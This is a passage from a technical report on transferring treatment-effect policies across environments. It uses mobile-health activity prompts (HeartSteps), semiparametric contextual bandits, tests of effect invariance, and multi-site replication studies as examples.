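In this case, the covariate records are enough to detect the problem. If location is effect-invariant for Ann too, her average effect must be 4 steps, not 46, so the two sets cannot both be effect-invariant once Ann is included. The algorithm stated by Saengkyongam and colleagues omits this check, but it would be easy to add.

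Estimation error can also distort step 4. Suppose prompts had no effect, and the estimated effect at each covariate value had a normal error with a standard deviation of 10 steps. The rule would prompt wherever the estimate was positive, and its calculated gain would average 4 steps, although its true gain would be zero. Larger sets of covariates usually have noisier estimates, so their gains tend to be overestimated more. An unstable set that passes the test by mistake could therefore be chosen. Wrongly accepting a set does less harm in ICP, where it can only remove variables from the answer.

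### When an unstable covariate is still useful

The extra assumption behind the worst-case result can also fail, for example when a covariate is slightly unstable but helps in every environment.

The simplified model from the section on effect invariance shows how much benefit can be lost by discarding such a covariate. In that model, the effect of a prompt, measured here in hundreds of steps, is 1 + 0.5X₂ + 0.5U, where X₂ is free time and U is how rested the user is. Recent activity is X₁ := cU + noise. Let X₂ have mean −2, so that prompts help about as often as they harm, and let X₁ have variance 2 for every user, with the noise supplying the variance that cU does not. The covariate records then look the same whatever the value of c.

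The effect-invariant policy uses only X₂ and prompts when 1 + 0.5X₂ is positive. A rule fitted to users with c = 1 would also use X₁ and prompt when 1 + 0.5X₂ + 0.25X₁ is positive.

| New user's c | Gain using X₂ alone (steps) | Gain using both covariates (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 24 |
| 0 | 20 | 16 |
| −1 | 20 | 8 |

If c is between 0.9 and 1 for all users, the effect-invariant policy loses about 4 steps per decision by ignoring activity, so its worst-case gain is not the largest possible. If some users have c = 0, activity gives no information about rest for them, so the extra assumption holds and ignoring activity is optimal in the worst case.

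In this model, the rule with both covariates is better whenever c is above about 0.45. Whether to use activity therefore depends on how much future users might differ from past ones, which the training data cannot show. With a small sample, a test would probably not detect the difference between c = 0.9 and c = 1, so the method would keep activity. That would be right for these users but harmful for a later user with c = −1.

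The policy can also lose value by using only one effect-invariant set at a time. In the example with the effect 20A + 20F + kAF, suppose both covariates have a standard deviation of 1. Prompting whenever A + F is positive gains about 11 steps whatever k is, because kAF averages to zero over the moments when this rule prompts. The effect-invariant policy can use only activity or free time, not both, and gains only 8 steps.

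### Adding a few outcomes from the new environment

Once the app has some outcomes from the new user, it can aim for the best policy for that user rather than the best worst case. The obvious approach is to estimate the new user's CATE from those outcomes alone, but a small sample gives a noisy estimate. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest using the stable effect as a constraint. Let τ_new(x) be the new user's effect given all the covariates. If S is effect-invariant, then

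E_new[τ_new(X) | X_S = x_S] = τ_S(x_S).

The new user's effects can vary with the remaining covariates, X_N, but they must average out to the effect already known from training.

To make this constraint easy to apply, they assume that the effect is separable, meaning that it is the sum of a part that depends on X_S and a part that depends on X_N:

τ_new(x) = f(x_S) + g(x_N).

Taking the mean given X_S and applying the constraint gives f(x_S) = τ_S(x_S) − E_new[g(X_N) | X_S = x_S]. Substituting this back gives

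τ_new(x) = τ_S(x_S) + g(x_N) − E_new[g(X_N) | X_S = x_S].

Now we only have to learn g from the new outcomes. If g is linear, the last term requires only the mean of X_N given X_S, which we can estimate once from covariate records without using outcomes. For other forms of g, we may have to re-estimate the last term each time the fitting procedure changes g.

In the model with rest and free time, X₁ has mean zero whatever X₂ is, so the new user's effect is

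τ_new(x) = 1 + 0.5x₂ + θx₁,

and θ is the only unknown. Without the constraint, a linear model would have to estimate an intercept and two slopes from the new user's data. If the app randomises prompts, the variance of the estimated effect, averaged over the covariates, is roughly proportional to the number of coefficients. The constraint therefore cuts it by about two thirds, as long as the training data are plentiful enough to make the error in τ_S negligible. For a user with c = −1, θ is −0.25. Once the app has learned this, it can gain 24 steps per decision, compared with 20 from ignoring activity and 8 from the rule fitted to users with c = 1.

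Separability rules out interactions such as kAF. A wrong constraint is a bigger problem, because more data will not correct it. If location were the only covariate and the app applied the constraint to Dev, it would have no effects left to estimate and would keep using the wrong ones however many outcomes it collected. The constraint is most useful when outcomes are scarce, and the app should be able to drop it when new data clearly contradict it.

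### Learning while the baseline changes

A contextual bandit algorithm chooses a treatment, observes the outcome, updates its estimates and repeats. Some of these algorithms assume that the treatment effect is stable while the baseline, the expected outcome without treatment, can change at any time. This is effect invariance with each moment as its own environment. Unlike in the zero-shot setting, the algorithm observes outcomes as it goes.

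Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017), in *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, developed such an algorithm for mobile health. They model the effect as a fixed linear function of d features, and allow the baseline to change arbitrarily from one decision to the next. The algorithm never has to estimate the baseline. If it sends a prompt with probability π, it calculates (T − π)Y, where T is 1 after a prompt and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this quantity is

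π(1 − π) · E[Y(1)] − (1 − π)π · E[Y(0)] = π(1 − π) · (effect of the prompt).

With a coin flip at home, this is 0.25 × (260 − 200) = 15 for Ben and 0.25 × (560 − 500) = 15 for Cara. Dividing by 0.25 gives the correct effect of 60 steps for both.

A higher baseline still makes the estimate noisier. If each user took exactly their mean number of steps, a single observation would give an estimate of either 520 or −400 for Ben, and either 1,120 or −1,000 for Cara. Subtracting a rough prediction of the baseline from Y would reduce this noise without adding bias, as long as the prediction did not depend on the current treatment.

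Regret is the total expected outcome lost by not choosing the best treatments. Greenewald and colleagues prove that, after n decisions, their algorithm's regret is at most of order d²√n, up to logarithmic factors. The average loss per decision therefore tends to zero, however complicated the baseline is. A standard algorithm that treats the whole outcome as a fixed linear function can have regret that grows in proportion to n if the baseline changes over time. They measure regret against the best policy that obeys the same limits on the probability of sending a prompt. In their experiments, they set these limits at 0.2 and 0.8. The limits keep the algorithm learning and prevent the app from sending prompts too often or too rarely.

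They also evaluated their algorithm on recorded data from HeartSteps. The algorithm raised step counts by an estimated 3.9% over the study's fixed randomisation, compared with 1.6% for the standard algorithm. The outcome was the logarithm of steps plus 0.5, so these percentages describe changes in a geometric mean rather than in total steps.

*Semiparametric Contextual Bandits* (Krishnamurthy, Wu and Syrgkanis, 2018) improved the bound to order d√n, again up to logarithmic factors. The comparison is with always choosing the best treatment, without limits on the probabilities. The bound matches the best possible rate for the easier problem with no changing baseline. The paper also proved that randomisation is essential. Suppose one of two treatments adds 1 to the outcome and the other adds 0. If the algorithm is deterministic, an adversary can predict its choice and set the baseline to −1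 whenever it is about to choose the better treatment, and to 0 otherwise. The outcome is then always 0 whichever treatment is better, so the algorithm cannot learn which one is, and in one of the two cases it will choose the worse treatment at least half the time.

The BOSE algorithm discards treatments that are clearly worse in the current context and randomises among the rest. It stops randomising when only one treatment remains. Stopping is safe if the effect is fixed, but decisions made without randomisation add nothing to the algorithm's estimate of the effect, so it could miss a later change. In simulations, BOSE did slightly worse than other algorithms when the outcome was a fixed linear function of the features, and much better when the baseline shifted.

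Later work has extended the approach:

- *Contextual Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm for Semiparametric Reward Model* (2019) applies the model to news recommendation, where a user's mood may change how likely they are to click on any article at all.
- *Power Constrained Bandits* (2020) allows the effect to depend on the full history rather than only the current context, which matters if people tire of prompts.
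- *RoME* (2023) is designed for mobile health and has a regret bound that depends only on the dimension of the effect model. It describes treatment effects as tending to be much more stable than the baseline.
- *Experimental Design for Semiparametric Bandits* (2025) plans which treatments to try in order to learn the effects efficiently. When there is a clear gap between the best treatment and the others, its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of decisions.

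The algorithms of Greenewald and colleagues and Krishnamurthy and colleagues take the features in the effect model as given and do not check whether the effect conditional on those features is stable. Data from earlier users could help, since the later HeartSteps trials already started their bandit algorithm from a prior distribution over its parameters. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest using an effect-invariant set to inform this prior, but leave open how best to do so.

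## Testing effect invariance, and a trial of activity prompts

The effect-invariant policy starts from a list of the covariate sets that are effect-invariant across the training environments. In practice we have to infer this list from data, and Saengkyongam and colleagues propose two hypothesis tests for this. For a given set S, the null hypothesis is that the CATE given X_S is the same in every training environment. We keep S on the list if the test does not reject this hypothesis. Both tests compare one treatment with a baseline. With several treatments, we can test each one against the baseline and correct for the number of comparisons.

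### The Wald test

The simpler test assumes that the effect is a linear function of the covariates in S. It fits one regression to the data from all environments, with three groups of terms:

Y ≈ αₑ·(1, X) + T·β·(1, X_S) + T·Bₑ·(1, X_S).

The coefficients αₑ describe the main effect and may differ between environments. The coefficients β describe the treatment effect in a reference environment, and Bₑ describes how the effect in environment e differs from that reference effect. If every Bₑ is zero, S is effect-invariant, so the test checks whether the estimates of Bₑ are further from zero than chance would explain.

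Ben is the reference environment, and location is the only covariate, coded 0 for home and 1 for work. A prompt adds 60 steps for Ben at home and removes 10 at work, so β = (60, −70). Cara takes 300 more steps than Ben in every cell, but her prompt effects are the same, so her B is (0, 0). Dev's effects are −10 at home and +60 at work, so his B is (−70, 140).

Let B̂ contain the estimates of all the Bₑ, and let V̂ be the estimated covariance matrix of √n·B̂, where n is the number of observations. The test statistic is

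n · B̂ᵀ V̂⁻¹ B̂.

With a single coefficient, the statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, squared. An estimated difference of −70 steps with a standard error of 30 gives 5.4, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.8. If S is effect-invariant, the statistic has approximately a chi-squared distribution, and the threshold grows with the number of coefficients.

The preprint and the journal version both print the statistic as n · B̂ᵀ V̂ B̂, without inverting V̂. This must be a misprint, because noisier estimates would then count as stronger evidence, and recording steps in units instead of hundreds would multiply the statistic by 100 million. The printed algorithm also has a separate coefficient vector for every environment on top of the common one, so the data cannot determine either. Treating one environment as the reference solves this. With ℓ environments, the chi-squared distribution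 then has (ℓ − 1)(1 + |S|) degrees of freedom, not the printed ℓ(1 + |S|). The code probably does this correctly, because in a simulation with two environments and one covariate, the printed number would lead to false rejections in about 1% of samples, whereas Saengkyongam and colleagues report about 5%.

### Centring and weighting

The regression above also assumes that the main effect is linear in X, which effect invariance does not require. If this assumption is wrong, the test can reject a set that is effect-invariant.

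Suppose prompts have no effect on two users, Gus and Hana. Gus takes 100 steps per half hour in the morning, 400 at midday and 100 in the evening. Hana takes 200 at all times. The app prompts both users with probability 75% at midday and 25% in the morning and evening. A regression that allows only a linear trend over the day cannot fit Gus's midday peak. Since prompts are most common at midday, their estimated effect includes part of the peak. Gus averages 280 steps after a prompt and 143 without one, so his apparent effect is 137 steps, while Hana's is zero. With enough data, the test would reject the hypothesis that the effects are equal.

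Saengkyongam and colleagues avoid this problem with an estimator from Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*. It requires the probability of treatment at each moment, which is known in a trial like HeartSteps, and makes two changes to the regression:

- **Weighting.** We choose a target probability of treatment q that depends only on X_S, such as 50%. Each observation gets a weight equal to the target probability of the treatment it received, divided by the actual probability. A midday prompt to Gus has weight 0.5/0.75 = 0.67, and a morning prompt has weight 0.5/0.25 = 2.
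- **Centring.** We replace T with T − q, which is +0.5 after a prompt and −0.5 otherwise.

After weighting, Gus's prompted and silent moments contain the same mix of times of day. Both average 200 steps, and the apparent effect disappears.

This works for any main effect. Let r(X) be the part of it that the regression misses. At a given X, the weighted average of (T − q)·r(X) is

q(1 − q)·r(X) − (1 − q)q·r(X) = 0.

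The missing part is therefore uncorrelated with the treatment terms and cannot bias their estimates. The bandit algorithm of Greenewald and colleagues relies on the same cancellation. Here, the protection from bias comes mostly from weighting. Centring matters when q varies with X_S. If q is constant and the main effect includes all the covariates in S, centring only moves part of the treatment term into the main effect and leaves the estimates of β and B unchanged.

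The missing part still adds noise, which lowers the test's power (its chance of detecting a real difference). V̂ also has to account for this noise. It is a sandwich estimator, which uses the actual residuals instead of assuming the regression is correct.

Boruvka and colleagues developed the estimator for micro-randomised trials, in which an app randomises treatment many times for each participant. Their example is an app for college students who smoke and drink heavily, which could send a mindfulness message after each of 28 questionnaires. One question was whether the messages affected smoking differently when a student's need for self-control had just risen. Their definition of the effect averages over all variables outside S, so researchers can test one covariate set at a time.

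Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that, if the effect is linear, the test's false rejection rate is at most the chosen level in the limit of large samples. The guarantee is pointwise, so the sample size needed for it to hold approximately can depend on the distribution of the data.

### The doubly robust test

The second test drops the assumption that the effect is linear. It converts each observation into a pseudo-outcome, a number whose average at given covariate values is the CATE. Let μ̄ₑ(x, t) be a model of the mean outcome in environment e, and let p̄(x) be a model of the probability of treatment. The pseudo-outcome is

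O = μ̄ₑ(x, 1) − μ̄ₑ(x, 0) + T·(Y − μ̄ₑ(x, 1))/p̄(x) − (1 − T)·(Y − μ̄ₑ(x, 0))/(1 − p̄(x)).

The first two terms are the effect according to the outcome model. The remaining terms correct it using the model's prediction error for this observation.

Suppose the app prompts Ben 40% of the time at home. His true means there are 260 steps with a prompt and 200 without, but the model predicts 250 and 200. If he receives a prompt and takes 300 steps, the pseudo-outcome is

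250 − 200 + (300 − 250)/0.4 = 175.

If he receives no prompt and takes 170 steps, it is

250 − 200 − (170 − 200)/0.6 = 100.

Neither number is close to the true effect of 60, but the average pseudo-outcome is correct. After a prompt, Ben takes 10 more steps on average than the model predicts. He gets a prompt 40% of the time, so the average is 50 + 0.4 × 10/0.4 = 60.

The method is called doubly robust because the average is correct if either model is correct. If the outcome model is right, its errors average to zero whatever treatment probability we divide them by. If both models are wrong, part of the error remains. With a treatment probability of 0.5 rather than the true 0.4, the example gives 50 + 0.4 × 10/0.5 = 58 instead of 60.

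The test has three steps:

1. Fit the two models on a random part of the data.
2. Calculate pseudo-outcomes for the rest.
3. Test whether their mean given X_S depends on the environment.

Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest the generalised covariance measure, among other options, for step 3. We predict the pseudo-outcome from X_S, predict the environment from X_S, and multiply the two prediction errors for each observation. If S is effect-invariant, the products average to zero.

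The products can also average zero when S is not effect-invariant. Suppose two users each spend half their time at home, one with Ben's effects and the other with Dev's. The first user's effect is 70 steps larger at home and 70 steps smaller at work, so the differences cancel. A weighted version of the measure can detect this by multiplying the products by a function of the covariates, such as +1 at home and −1 at work. Saengkyongam and colleagues use this version in their simulations.

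*Model-based causal feature selection* (2023) proposes a similar pair of tests for full invariance, one based on a Wald statistic and one on the covariance measure. According to the paper, existing nonparametric tests for ICP often have low power or too many false rejections. The paper proves a uniform guarantee for its covariance-based test, meaning that one sample size is enough for all the distributions covered.

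### Estimating the effect

Once a set has passed, we need to estimate its CATE to build a policy. One option is the DR-learner, which regresses the pseudo-outcomes on X_S using any regression method. Saengkyongam and colleagues instead use Nie and Wager's R-learner for their policies.

The R-learner starts from the mean outcome at x without regard to treatment, m(x), and the probability of treatment, p(x). If μ₀(x) is the mean outcome without treatment, then m(x) = μ₀(x) + p(x)τ(x). Subtracting this from the outcome leaves

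Y − m(X) = (T − p(X))·τ(X) + noise.

With Ben at home and a 40% chance of a prompt, m is 224. His mean is 36 steps above this after a prompt (0.6 × 60) and 24 steps below it without one (−0.4 × 60). The R-learner first estimates m and p, using any prediction method, and then fits the function τ by minimising the squared error in this equation. Small errors in m and p have little effect on the estimate of τ.

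The two learners can produce different estimates when S omits a covariate that the original policy used. The DR-learner estimates the ordinary average effect given X_S. The R-learner gives more weight to covariate values where the treatment probability is close to 50%, since these carry the most information about the effect. The two agree if the treatment probability is constant.

### Simulations

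Saengkyongam and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data with 1,000 to 8,000 observations from two environments. The report's earlier example with rest and free time comes from the same model. It has three covariates, and of their seven non-empty subsets only {X₂} is effect-invariant. The probability of treatment depended on all three covariates, and the tests used its true value.

| Main effect | Treatment effect | Wald test | Doubly robust test |
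|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Correct 5% level, higher power | Correct 5% level |
| Nonlinear | Linear | Correct 5% level, much less power than in the first row but slightly more than the other test | Correct 5% level |
| Nonlinear | Nonlinear | Rejects {X₂} too often | Correct 5% level |

In every row, larger samples led to more frequent rejections of the sets that were not effect-invariant.

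The Wald test fails in the last row because the best straight line through a curve depends on where the data lie. The treatment effect given X₂ = x was 1 + 0.5x² + 0.5x³ in both environments, but the variance of X₂ differed. For a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v, the best linear approximation to this curve is

(1 + 0.5v) + 1.5v·x.

With a variance of 1, this is 1.5 + 1.5x, and with a variance of 5 it is 3.5 + 7.5x. The test detects a real difference between the lines, although the effect itself is the same. More data makes the false rejection more likely. Patel found a similar problem in tests of full invariance.

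The doubly robust test avoids this error but is less sensitive, because it uses only part of the data for the test itself and because dividing by treatment probabilities makes the pseudo-outcomes noisy. The treatment probabilities were known in these simulations, so the test could tolerate a poor outcome model. The results do not show how it performs when both models have to be estimated.

### Activity prompts in HeartSteps

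HeartSteps could send a suggestion at up to five decision points a day, about two and a half hours apart, and it randomised whether to do so at each one. It sent nothing if its sensors indicated that the participant was unavailable, for example because they were already walking. The 27 participants in the analysis averaged 160 decision points each. The outcome was the logarithm of the step count over the next 30 minutes.

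Saengkyongam and colleagues considered four possible effect modifiers:

- time of day, in bands
- location (home, work or elsewhere)
- step variability, meaning how much the participant's step count around that time of day had varied over the past week
- app engagement, meaning how often the participant used the app.

The main effect also included the previous half hour's steps, the previous day's steps and the temperature.

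They applied the Wald test for effect invariance and one of the ICP tests for full invariance to the subsets of these four covariates. The ICP test rejected every subset at the 5% level. The Wald test did not reject five of them:

| Covariates | p-value for effect invariance |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 0.61 |
| Time of day, step variability | 0.58 |
| Step variability | 0.53 |
| Time of day, location | 0.09 |
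| Time of day, location, step variability | 0.08 |

Full invariance fails whichever of these covariates we use, but the data do not rule out a common effect given time of day.

All eight subsets that include app engagement had p-values close to zero, perhaps because engagement indicates different things in different people. One user might open the app often because the suggestions are helpful, and another to check a step count they would have reached anyway. Engagement would then be an unstable proxy for motivation, like recent activity in the earlier example. This explanation is a guess, since the test shows only that the effects differ.

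The results for location are less clear. The test rejected location alone, and location with step variability, but accepted both sets once they included time of day. This could happen if users are at home at different times and the effect depends on the time. But each added term also adds 26 coefficients to the test, which can hide a difference that a smaller test would detect. When Saengkyongam and colleagues left out the first user, the set of time of day and location no longer passed.

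Because the outcome is a logarithm, these results concern proportional effects, and the policy comparison below concerns average log steps rather than total steps.

### Choosing prompts for a user left out

Because the trial was over, Saengkyongam and colleagues could not try a new policy on a new participant, so they left out one user at a time. They used the other 26 to find the sets that passed the Wald test, estimated the effects with the R-learner, and selected a policy using the left-out user's covariate records. They compared it with a policy fitted to all four covariates and with one that prompted at random.

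To score the policies, they fitted a linear regression to the left-out user's data. They drew 1,000 moments from that user's records, let the policy decide whether to send a prompt at each one, and calculated the outcome by adding a residual to the regression's prediction. The score was the average outcome under the policy minus the average outcome if the app never sent a prompt.

The effect-invariant policy had a slightly higher mean and median score than both alternatives. It beat the policy with all four covariates for 17 of the 27 users, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p = 0.008. Twenty-seven coin flips would produce at least 17 heads about 12% of the time, but the signed-rank test also takes the size of each difference into account, so the low p-value must come from the wins being larger than the losses. The p-value is probably too low, because the test assumes independent comparisons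 and any two of these shared 25 of their 26 training users.

Repeating the search for stable sets with each user left out in turn was good practice, because it kept that user's outcomes out of the choice of policy. Noise in the scoring regression should then not favour either policy on average. But the regression assumes that each user's effects are linear in the same four covariates, so the comparison cannot show what happens when that assumption is wrong.

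The comparison also does not show that stability caused the improvement. The effect-invariant policy used at most three covariates, and a policy with fewer covariates is less noisy because it has fewer coefficients to estimate. Comparing it with policies based on equally small sets of covariates that failed the test would separate the two explanations. It would also be useful to compare the policy with sending a prompt at every opportunity. In theory, the effect-invariant policy is guaranteed to do at least as well, but Saengkyongam and colleagues did not report this comparison.

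The analysis left out the ten participants who never interacted with the app. A real deployment would include such people, and prompts probably work less well for them.

### What it means for a set to pass

With only 160 decisions per user, a set can easily pass even though the effects differ.

Suppose the app prompts each user half the time, and a user's half-hour step counts have a standard deviation of 300. The standard error of one user's average effect is then 300 × √(1/80 + 1/80), or 47 steps. Suppose also that the true average effects vary between users, with a mean of 20 steps and a standard deviation of 24, so that prompts reduce walking for about one user in five. A test at the 5% level would then reject the hypothesis that all 27 users have the same average effect in only about 23% of such trials. With four times as many decisions per user, it would reject the hypothesis in about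 83% of trials.

The simulations do not settle how reliable the Wald test is in HeartSteps. Their smallest samples had about 500 observations in each of two environments, whereas HeartSteps has 160 in each of 27, and its regression estimates at least ten coefficients for each user. Wald tests with so many coefficients and so few observations tend to reject too often, because the sandwich estimator often understates the variance in small samples. The rejections are therefore also less certain than their p-values suggest, although over-rejection is unlikely to explain why engagement alone failed the test when three-covariate sets did not.

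Unstable sets that pass by mistake become candidates for the policy. The usual correction for testing many subsets would let more unstable sets pass, because it makes rejection harder. A higher significance level, such as 20%, would exclude more of them, but also some stable ones. An equivalence test would be stricter, accepting a set only if the data showed that its effects differed by less than some tolerance. With 160 noisy decisions per user, few sets would pass unless the tolerance was large.

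When there are many covariates, Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest first using a method such as Lasso regression to remove those that do not help estimate the CATE. This reduces the number of subsets, but it can mistakenly remove a covariate that every stable set must include.

### Effects that change over time

Saengkyongam and colleagues treat a user's decision points as independent, apart from differences between times of day. Correlation in the main effect violates this assumption, but it does not distort the standard error of the treatment effect, because the app randomises each prompt independently. If Ben has an energetic week, for example, all his step counts rise, but the extra steps are spread evenly over prompted and unprompted moments.

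The test can go wrong when the effect itself is correlated across decisions. If a sore knee makes prompts useless for two weeks, the 50 or so decisions in that period are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50. The test would treat them as independent and could reject a set even if the long-run effects were the same for everyone.

Other analyses of prompting trials allow for correlation within participants. Atluri did this with Boruvka and colleagues' estimator, as did *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*, a study of messages to trainee doctors. The usual correction treats each participant as one independent unit, so it needs many participants for each coefficient and cannot work when every participant is a separate environment with their own coefficients. A test for HeartSteps would instead need to model how quickly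 the correlation fades within each user.

The effect of HeartSteps prompts seems to have changed during the trial. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, the protocol for a later trial, reports that a suggestion raised the average step count by 24%, but that the effect did not last throughout the study. *About this sample code*, from d3center, a research centre at the University of Michigan, describes a later analysis of the same data, which found that suggestions in the first week had a stronger effect on activity at the end of the study than those in the fourth.

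If everyone's response fades in the same way, users who stayed in the trial for different lengths of time will have different average effects. Adding the week of the trial to the covariates would solve this. Fading caused by the prompts themselves is harder to deal with. Boruvka and colleagues point out that the effect of the current treatment, averaged over a person's history, depends on how often that person received earlier treatments. They recommend always reporting the distribution of treatments alongside the effect. An effect that is stable across 27 users under the trial's prompting schedule may therefore change once the app starts sending more prompts.

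### Data from adaptive algorithms

Both tests require treatment probabilities that do not depend on earlier outcomes. The first HeartSteps trial met this condition, but the second and third used a bandit algorithm that adjusted the probabilities as it learned.

Adaptive data can mislead. Suppose each prompt appears to help (+1) or harm (−1) with equal probability, so its true average effect is zero. The app sends one prompt, stops if the result is −1, and sends a second if it is +1. Half of users then have an average of −1, a quarter have 0 and a quarter have +1. The mean of these estimates is −0.25, because later data never correct a bad first result. Users who are identical except for luck also have different estimates and different amounts of data.

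Weighting by the known probabilities removes the bias if the app never stops prompting entirely. But the weighted estimates may not follow a normal distribution, even in large samples, and the Wald test's threshold depends on normality. Statisticians have developed methods for such data, but Saengkyongam and colleagues leave open how to build them into tests of effect invariance. Their guarantees for the effect-invariant policy still hold with adaptive data if we already know which sets are effect-invariant.

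## How stable conditional effects are across real study sites

The HeartSteps data are too noisy to show how often treatment effects are stable. Experiments that many sites run with the same protocol are a better check, because each site randomises treatment among its own participants. In the largest analysis of such experiments, Jin and colleagues' main finding was that adjusting for recorded covariates did not account for the differences between sites. Whether this counts against effect invariance depends on what they adjusted for and how they measured the remaining difference.

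### Splitting the difference between two sites

Let P be a site with complete data and Q a site where we want to know the effect. Their average effects are E_P[τ_P(X)] and E_Q[τ_Q(X)], where τ_P and τ_Q are the CATEs at the two sites. If we subtract one from the other, then add and subtract E_Q[τ_P(X)], we get

θ_Q − θ_P = { E_Q[τ_P(X)] − E_P[τ_P(X)] } + E_Q[τ_Q(X) − τ_P(X)].

The part in braces is the contribution of covariate shift, since it averages the same CATE over two different groups of people. The rest is the contribution of conditional shift, which is the change in the CATE averaged over the people at the new site.

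For the walking app, with Ann as the source, the split is as follows:

| New user | Covariate shift | Conditional shift | Difference in average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | +42 | 0 | +42 |
| Cara | +42 | 0 | +42 |
| Dev | +42 | −42 | 0 |

Prompts have the same average effect on Ann and Dev, 4 steps, but help them in opposite places. Adjusting Ann's data to match Dev's location record therefore changes the prediction of Dev's average effect from 4, which is correct, to 46, which is wrong. Lal, Zheng and Ejdemyr (2023) point out in *A Framework for Generalization and Transportation of Causal Estimates under Covariate Shift* that reweighting cannot correct for a changed conditional average treatment effect without prior knowledge of how it changed.

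A nonzero conditional shift disproves effect invariance given the recorded covariates. The shift can also be zero when invariance fails, because increases in the CATE at some covariate values can cancel decreases at others.

### What the replication projects found

Jin and colleagues used 680 studies of 25 hypotheses from two projects. In Many Labs 1, 36 sites volunteered to repeat well-known experiments, such as one on whether people choose differently when a question describes losses instead of gains. In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories repeated experiments on moral judgement with 29 groups of participants. The Pipeline organisers invited laboratories with access to people in whom they expected the original finding to hold, so large differences between sites would be more surprising there. The covariates were demographic variables such as age, gender, education, income and political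 ideology.

For each hypothesis and every pair of sites, they pretended that one site had recorded only covariates and built a 95% prediction interval for that site's estimate. The interval allows for sampling error at both sites, so it should contain the estimate about 95% of the time if its assumptions hold.

| Assumption | Centre of the interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | The other site's estimate | Coverage below 95% |
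| Covariate shift only | The estimate after adjusting for covariates | Coverage below 95%, sometimes lower than with no adjustment |
| Limited conditional shift (their proposal) | The adjusted estimate | 95% coverage for most hypotheses |
| Worst-case conditional shift | None (lower and upper bounds) | 95% coverage, but much wider intervals |

Adjusting for covariates did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the target, and it could lower coverage because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. For example, if conditional shift varied between pairs of sites with the same standard deviation as the sampling error, a nominal 95% interval that ignored the shift would cover the target about 83% of the time. If the shift's standard deviation were twice that of the sampling error, coverage would fall to about 62%.

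This is stronger evidence against full invariance than against effect invariance. The covariate-shift intervals assume that the whole outcome distribution given the covariates is the same at both sites, so they could also fail because outcomes are more variable at the new site. Some of the 25 hypotheses also concern a mean outcome instead of a treatment effect, and a mean outcome can shift even if effect invariance holds. But most of the hypotheses concern average treatment effects, and measures of overall variation such as I² could not have shown that demographic differences leave so much of the variation unexplained.

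### A small shift on one scale can be a large one on another

Earlier studies had suggested that conditional shift is usually larger than covariate shift. Jin and colleagues found the reverse once they standardised both. Their measure of covariate shift, t_X, is the typical difference between the sites' covariate means, in standard deviations. If mean age differs by 0.3 standard deviations and mean education by 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated, then

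t_X = √((0.3² + 0.1²)/2) = 0.22.

To standardise the conditional shift, they use the pseudo-outcome from the doubly robust test without its outcome model:

φ = TY/π − (1 − T)Y/(1 − π),

where π is the probability of treatment. With a coin flip, φ is 2Y for a treated person and −2Y for an untreated one. The standardised conditional shift, t_Y|X, is the conditional shift divided by s, the standard deviation of φ − τ_P(X) at the source site.

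For most pairs of sites, t_Y|X was no larger in absolute value than t_X. Pairs with one site in the United States and one abroad tended to have larger shifts of both kinds than pairs within the United States. Covariate shift therefore helps to predict the size of the conditional shift, even though it does not explain it. This is the basis of their proposed interval:

adjusted estimate ± t_X · s.

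The result can still allow a large conditional shift, because s is usually large. Suppose the app prompts by coin flip and half-hour step counts have a standard deviation of 300. If we measure steps from their average, φ has a standard deviation of about 600. With t_X = 0.1, the interval allows a conditional shift of 60 steps in either direction, which could cancel the benefit of a prompt at home. If the CATE varies little with the covariates, covariate shift has little effect in steps. The conditional shift can then be the larger of the two in steps, even when it is the smaller after standardising.

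### The random-shift model

Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which sites differ by chance. The model divides the population into many equally common types of people, defined by both observed covariates X and hidden variables U. At each new site, every type becomes more or less common, at random and independently of the others. If there were 100 types, and each became either half as common or one and a half times as common, the mean of any variable that depends only on type would typically move by about 0.05 standard deviations.

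For any quantity ψ, such as a covariate or φ − τ_P(X), the difference between its sample means at the two sites then has variance

(1/n_P + 1/n_Q) · Var(ψ) + δ² · Var(E[ψ | X, U]),

where n_P and n_Q are the sample sizes and δ measures the strength of the random changes. The left-hand term is ordinary sampling error. The other term counts only the part of ψ that depends on what type of person someone is. For a covariate, that is all of it. But φ also depends on the random assignment of treatment, which works the same way at every site, so random changes in the mix of people move it less relative to its standard deviation.

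The model makes the pattern plausible, but it alone doesn't guarantee 95% coverage. If the standardised conditional shift had the same variance as the shift in each covariate, it would exceed t_X about a third of the time. For t_X to hold as a limit 95% of the time, the conditional shift must typically be about half the size of the covariate shifts or smaller. Sampling error also contributes equally to both measures. With 100 participants at each of two identical sites, both would typically be about 0.14, so some of the agreement between them reflects sampling error rather than real differences between populations.

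When data from other experiments at the same sites are available, the observed ratios of t_Y|X to t_X can replace the fixed limit of 1. Jin and colleagues tested this by using data on some hypotheses to set the limits, then applying those limits to other hypotheses. Coverage was close to 95%, and the intervals were much shorter than the worst-case ones.

They restrict their conclusions to settings like these, where researchers try to keep everything the same but differences arise anyway. The model would not apply if one site recruited students and another middle-aged people, or if sites changed the experimental materials. If every site recruited to the same demographic quotas, t_X would be close to zero whatever happened to the hidden variables. The model also seems to describe app users poorly, since one person isn't a slightly altered copy of another.

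To check their results outside this setting, they analysed four hypotheses in 13 participant panels that other researchers had chosen to be different. Adjusting for covariates alone again gave too little coverage. The proposed intervals reached 95% coverage but were wider than necessary, probably because the researchers had picked panels that differed more in recorded variables than in hidden ones.

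### Job programmes and survey experiments

Effects are more likely to be stable across sites in replications of psychology experiments, because the treatment is usually a short text or task that every site can copy. Social programmes are harder to copy. In *Is it who you are or where you are?*, Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) reanalysed three American welfare-to-work experiments with 69,399 participants at 59 sites. Each site randomised access to a job training programme, and the main outcomes were employment and earnings two years later.

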